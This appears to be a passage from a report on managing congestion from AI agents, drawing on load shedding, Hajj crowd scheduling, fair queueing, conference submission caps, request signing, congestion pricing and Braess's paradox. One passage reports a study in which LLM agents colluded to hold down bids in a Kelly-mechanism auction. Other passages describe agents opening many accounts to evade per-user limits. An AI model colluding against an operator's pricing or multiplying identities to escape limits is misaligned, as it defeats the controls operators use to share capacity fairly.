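If refusing a request takes 5% as much work as answering it, this server can still answer 88 requests a second when 320 arrive. When 1,000 arrive it can answer 53, and at 2,000 it spends all its time refusing requests and answers none. Load shedding therefore greatly raises the load at which the server collapses, but doesn't rule out collapse.

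It therefore helps if clients stop retrying. InfoQ (2025) reports that Netflix reduces or halts retries while its servers are shedding load, and under heavy load allows only high-priority ones. Netflix can do this because it controls both the client and server software. An API provider whose clients belong to other companies can only ask them to limit their retries.

The server also has to choose which requests to refuse. *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix* (Mendiratta) describes letting user-initiated requests take capacity from less critical traffic. That distinction is less clear with agents, because a person may be waiting for an agent's answer or may have started the agent last week and forgotten about it. If owners can mark their agents' requests as urgent, they have a strong incentive to do so.

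### Appointments for pilgrims

Saudi Arabia limits entry to the Jamarat Bridge, where the 2006 crush occurred, by giving pilgrims a timetable. Haase, Kasper and colleagues explain how they produced the timetable in *A Pilgrim Scheduling Approach to Increase Safety During the Hajj* (2019). Each registered group of about 250 people gets a route and a time slot. Their program first spreads the groups out so that no street, crossing or ramp exceeds its limit. It then moves the slots as close as possible to the times the groups asked for, and a simulation checks the result.

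The authorities used the timetable in 2007–2014 and 2016–2017, and no crowd disaster occurred in those years. They didn't use it in 2015, when a crush nearby killed 769 people by the official count. But the authorities also built a bigger bridge, made most of the roads to it one-way and opened a metro line. Before these changes, seven of the 17 years from 1990 to 2006 had a disaster in the area. At that rate, the chance of a disaster in at most one of the next 11 years would have been about 1 in 40. So the programme as a whole probably worked, but nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the timetable.

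Many pilgrims come without registering and ignore the timetable. Haase and colleagues therefore keep registered pilgrims off the bridge's lower levels at the most popular times, because the unregistered ones will be there. Registered pilgrims lose their preferred slots even though they follow the rules. Any system that can limit only the users it recognises has this problem.

### Fair shares and false names

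A per-user limit protects light users from heavy ones. The simplest kind is a fixed rate limit. Fair queueing, which Nagle proposed for computer networks in 1985, instead gives each user a turn and divides whatever light users leave over among the others. Suppose three users share a server that can handle 100 requests a second:

| User | Wants | Requests served in random order | Fixed limit of 33 each | Fair queueing |
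|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 16 | 33 | 40 |
| C | 200 | 80 | 33 | 50 |
| Unused | | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Fair queueing gives A and B everything they want and wastes no capacity. But if C opens 20 accounts and sends 10 requests a second from each, the server counts 22 users and gives each about 4.5 requests a second. C's accounts get 91 in total, which is more than C got with no protection. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and it is especially easy with agents because starting another copy takes seconds.

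The opposite problem arises when many agents share one account. A provider that treats accounts equally gives a team of 500 agents the same share as a single agent, and the team has to divide it. *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, a Stanford student project by Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De, tested ways to divide such a share. It ran 30 jobs of 11 model calls each under a shared limit of 20 calls a minute. The jobs hit the limit 1,798 times when each backed off separately, compared with about 300 times when all calls went through a central queue.

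Yet the average job took almost as long with the queue (729 seconds) as without it (745 seconds). When jobs arrived in bursts, it took longer with the queue. This makes sense because 330 calls at 20 a minute take about 16 minutes in any order, so the scheduler can only change which jobs finish first. When Yalcinkaya and colleagues gave priority to jobs with the fewest calls outstanding, the average fell to 479 seconds, but the slowest jobs barely improved. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

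### Five papers per author

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, applied a per-user limit to people to conserve reviewers' attention, allowing each author at most five papers for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2025 and 2026 editions each received about 800 papers, and AI has made papers much easier to produce. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

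The public list from STOC shows 1,665 papers. If three members of the 99-person programme committee read each paper, each member reads about 50, up from 24. The cap of five papers per author did constrain some people. One author appears on exactly five papers among the first 40 submission numbers. But the cap doesn't limit the number of authors, so 333 people writing alone could submit 1,665 papers without breaking the rule.

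We can't tell how many papers would have been submitted without the cap. The machine-learning conference ICLR set a looser cap of 20 papers per author, and STOC reports that ICLR's submissions still rose to 60,000 from 20,000 a year earlier. ICLR says that fewer than 0.2% of its authors had exceeded 20 the previous year, so its cap could hardly have reduced the total much. ICLR also allows only one paper per person if none of the paper's authors is qualified to review, and it worries that this will tempt qualified researchers to be listed as authors on papers they didn't work on.

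STOC makes false names harder to use by requiring all authors to be human, take public responsibility for the paper and submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains it. The video works a little like a submission fee, but it takes time instead of money. This seems more promising than the cap, because every extra paper needs another video no matter how many names are involved.

### Telling a service who the agent is

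Few websites can ask an agent for a video, so engineers have proposed that agents sign their requests. In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the company operating an agent publishes a cryptographic key, the agent signs each request with a matching secret key, and the website checks the signature. A working group of the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, took up the idea in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests the same year.

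A signature shows which company operates the agent, but not whom it is working for. If a website gives each signing company one allowance, millions of ChatGPT users have to share it. Adding a separate identifier for each user would fix that but also let websites track people.

Signing doesn't stop someone from creating a thousand keys either. A per-user limit holds only if each identity depends on something scarce, such as a verified person, a registered company or a deposit. An agent that doesn't sign can often pass for a person with a browser. If websites limit signed agents more strictly than everyone else, honest operators will be in the same position as the registered pilgrims.

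### What a congestion charge is for

People who join a queue notice their own delay, but not the delay they cause. In the simple queue from the start, with a capacity of 100 requests a second, we can calculate both. Adding one request increases everyone else's combined waiting time by λ/(μ − λ)²:

| Arrivals per second | Time the request itself takes | Delay it adds for others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 20 ms |
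| 90 | 100 ms | 900 ms |
| 99 | 1 s | 99 s |

At 99 arrivals a second, an agent will send a request that is worth a two-second wait, even though this adds 99 seconds in total to the others' waits. A congestion charge bills the sender for that delay. Stockholm tried one in the first half of 2006 for cars entering or leaving the inner city, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth.

The operator has to know how much a second of delay harms other users, which is hard when one is running a backup and another is handling an emergency. Most AI providers charge the same price per token at any hour, so their prices don't reflect congestion. The half-price batch services that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2024 for jobs that can wait up to a day are a partial exception.

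Prices favour whoever can pay, which isn't always whoever needs the capacity most. A trading bot that stands to make ten cents from a request will outbid a charity's agent that can afford only five, even if the charity is trying to find someone a bed for the night. Base drove out wasteful bots by raising its minimum fee, but such a fee also discourages ordinary people who make small payments. An operator could give everyone a free allowance and charge only above it, but it would then need to know who everyone is, because people could again gain by opening 20 accounts.

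### Bidding for a share

In the Kelly mechanism, users' bids set the price. Each user pays their bid and gets a share of the capacity in proportion to it, so someone whose bid is 30% of the total gets 30% of the capacity. The operator doesn't need to know what anyone's work is worth. Users gain nothing by splitting a bid among 20 accounts, because the 20 small shares add up to the same capacity for the same money.

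If all users took the price as given, the capacity would go to those who value it most. But a large user knows that bidding more also raises the price of the units it already gets. Suppose a company values each of 100 units at £1, and hundreds of small users value them at 50p. Giving every unit to the company would produce the most value, £100. When users bid selfishly, the price settles at about 50p and the company stops at 50 units, because one more would cost it 50p plus another 50p in higher prices for the units it already gets. The capacity is then worth £50 to the company and £25 to the others, so a quarter of the possible value is lost.

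Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that selfish bidding loses at most a quarter of the total value users could get from the resource. Their proof assumes that each extra unit is worth no more to a user than the one before. An agent that can do nothing with fewer than 40 units breaks that assumption, as do many computing jobs.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tested the mechanism with agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a two-agent game, each agent valued the whole resource at 2. If both bid selfishly, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half, and its profit rises to 0.9. Agents told to think only about the current round bid selfishly, while agents given ten rounds and a prompt explaining that lower bids would help them all lowered their bids together.

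The agents gain only because they pay the operator less. Each still gets half of the resource, so the capacity produces no more value than before. The paper treats this as cooperation that improves efficiency, which is true for the agents, but to the operator it looks like collusion, and it makes the price useless as a sign that capacity is short.

The prompt advised agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones, so the test shows that they can hold down a price with this advice, but not whether they would think of the strategy themselves. When agents in larger groups saw only the total of all bids, they behaved erratically and didn't reach the cooperative result. An operator could hide individual bids to make collusion harder, but prices might become unstable.

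### Obstacles and corridors

Changing the layout is appealing because nobody has to be identified, charged or turned away. The best-known proposal for crowds is to put an obstacle just in front of an exit to reduce pressure at the door. Researchers have argued about it for more than 15 years.

*Systematic experimental investigation of the obstacle effect* (Feliciani, Zuriguel and colleagues, 2020) analysed trials with up to 181 Spanish soldiers and a 75 cm door. The obstacle was a cylinder one metre wide that weighed about a tonne. When the soldiers pushed, the cylinder made the crowd denser and reduced the flow through the door. The worst congestion moved to the gaps between the cylinder and the wall, as if one bottleneck had become two. But the crowd also swayed less and put less pressure on the doorpost.

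It's hard to say whether that is safer. Less swaying means fewer falls, but in crushes compression kills more people than trampling does, and density makes compression worse. Feliciani and colleagues advise against obstacles at most events. When people weren't pushing, the obstacle seemed to guide them through in a more orderly way, though there were only three trials with it and three without. Much of the dispute may come from comparing calm crowds with pushing ones.

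Barriers before an entrance have clearer effects. Adrian and colleagues had groups of students enter an imaginary concert through a gate half a metre wide, at the end of a corridor between 1.2 and 5.6 metres wide. The wider the corridor, the more tightly people packed together near the gate, because more of them could compete for it from the sides. The flow through the gate didn't depend on the corridor's width. The groups differed in size, which may have affected the densities, but the narrow corridor seems to have made the wait less crowded without making it longer.

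The researchers also tried to make people think about queuing by mentioning queues beforehand and showing them a picture of one. This didn't reduce the density. Students who had seen the queue were more likely to say that they had pushed, 63% compared with 53% of those who had seen a crowd. A pair of barriers worked better than a reminder to queue, much as a new division of roles helped Cursor's agents more than better prompts did.

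The central queue in the Stanford project resembles the narrow corridor, since it made the wait more orderly but hardly any shorter.

### A new road that makes trips longer

Adding capacity can also backfire. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can lengthen everyone's trip. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End by one of two routes:

- Start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on that road, and A to End always takes 45.
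- Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and B to End takes T/100.

The drivers split evenly, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 use the link, each short road takes 40 minutes and the whole trip takes 80. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either old route would take 85 minutes.

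Whether the link does harm depends on the traffic:

| Drivers | Trip without the link | Trip with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 min | 40 min |
| 3,000 | 60 min | 60 min |
| 4,000 | 65 min | 80 min |

A city that tested its link on a quiet day would think it a great success. The same could happen with agents. For example, every job might need a model and then a database, each available as a fast shared service or a slow private one, with a technical restriction that stops any job from using both shared services. If a new connector removes that restriction, every agent picks the fast option twice, and both shared services fill up. This example is hypothetical, but it only requires agents that choose the quickest route for themselves.

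A planner who could direct the traffic would solve the problem by sending 500 of the 4,000 drivers over the link, which would bring the average trip down to 64.7 minutes. A toll on the two short roads equal to the delay each driver causes would lead to the same result. Even with the best possible use, the link saves only about 20 seconds per trip compared with having no link, which suggests that the city should have spent the money elsewhere.

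Adding capacity is usually still the right response to a real shortage. GitHub's expansion gave it room that limits could not have provided. But on Base, failed attempts used nearly all the new capacity for a while, so an operator needs to check who will use any capacity it adds.

### Who can impose what

One department controlled all the ramp meters in Minneapolis and St Paul. If each ramp had belonged to a different company, each company would have wanted to leave its own ramp unmetered, because its customers would have got on sooner while everyone on the freeway shared the delay.

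An API provider is in the department's position, because it controls the point through which all requests to its service pass. Providers can limit agents from many firms without those firms' agreement, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and as of late 2026 this is the most common measure. Providers can also set their own prices, although one that charges more at busy times may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

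System-wide limits are harder to impose when a job crosses several companies' systems. An agent may use one firm's model, save code with a second and make a payment through a third. Each firm sees only its own load, and none can reserve capacity at all three in advance. If the third refuses the request, the first two firms' work may be wasted.

Web standards let a service ask an agent to slow down, though the agent can ignore the request, and let the service check which company runs the agent. Since 2012, the standards have included an error code for "too many requests", which can come with a time to wait. In 2024, the IETF published a general method for signing web requests, which Web Bot Auth builds on.

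Only a public authority can impose a limit on something that no single company owns. The SEC could halt trading in a share on every American exchange at once, and road authorities can meter or charge for traffic on streets that several robotaxi companies use. No equivalent exists yet for agents on the internet. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't limit how many requests their agents send. A regulator that wanted such a limit would first need to know how much of the load comes from agents, which even GitHub's incident reports don't show.
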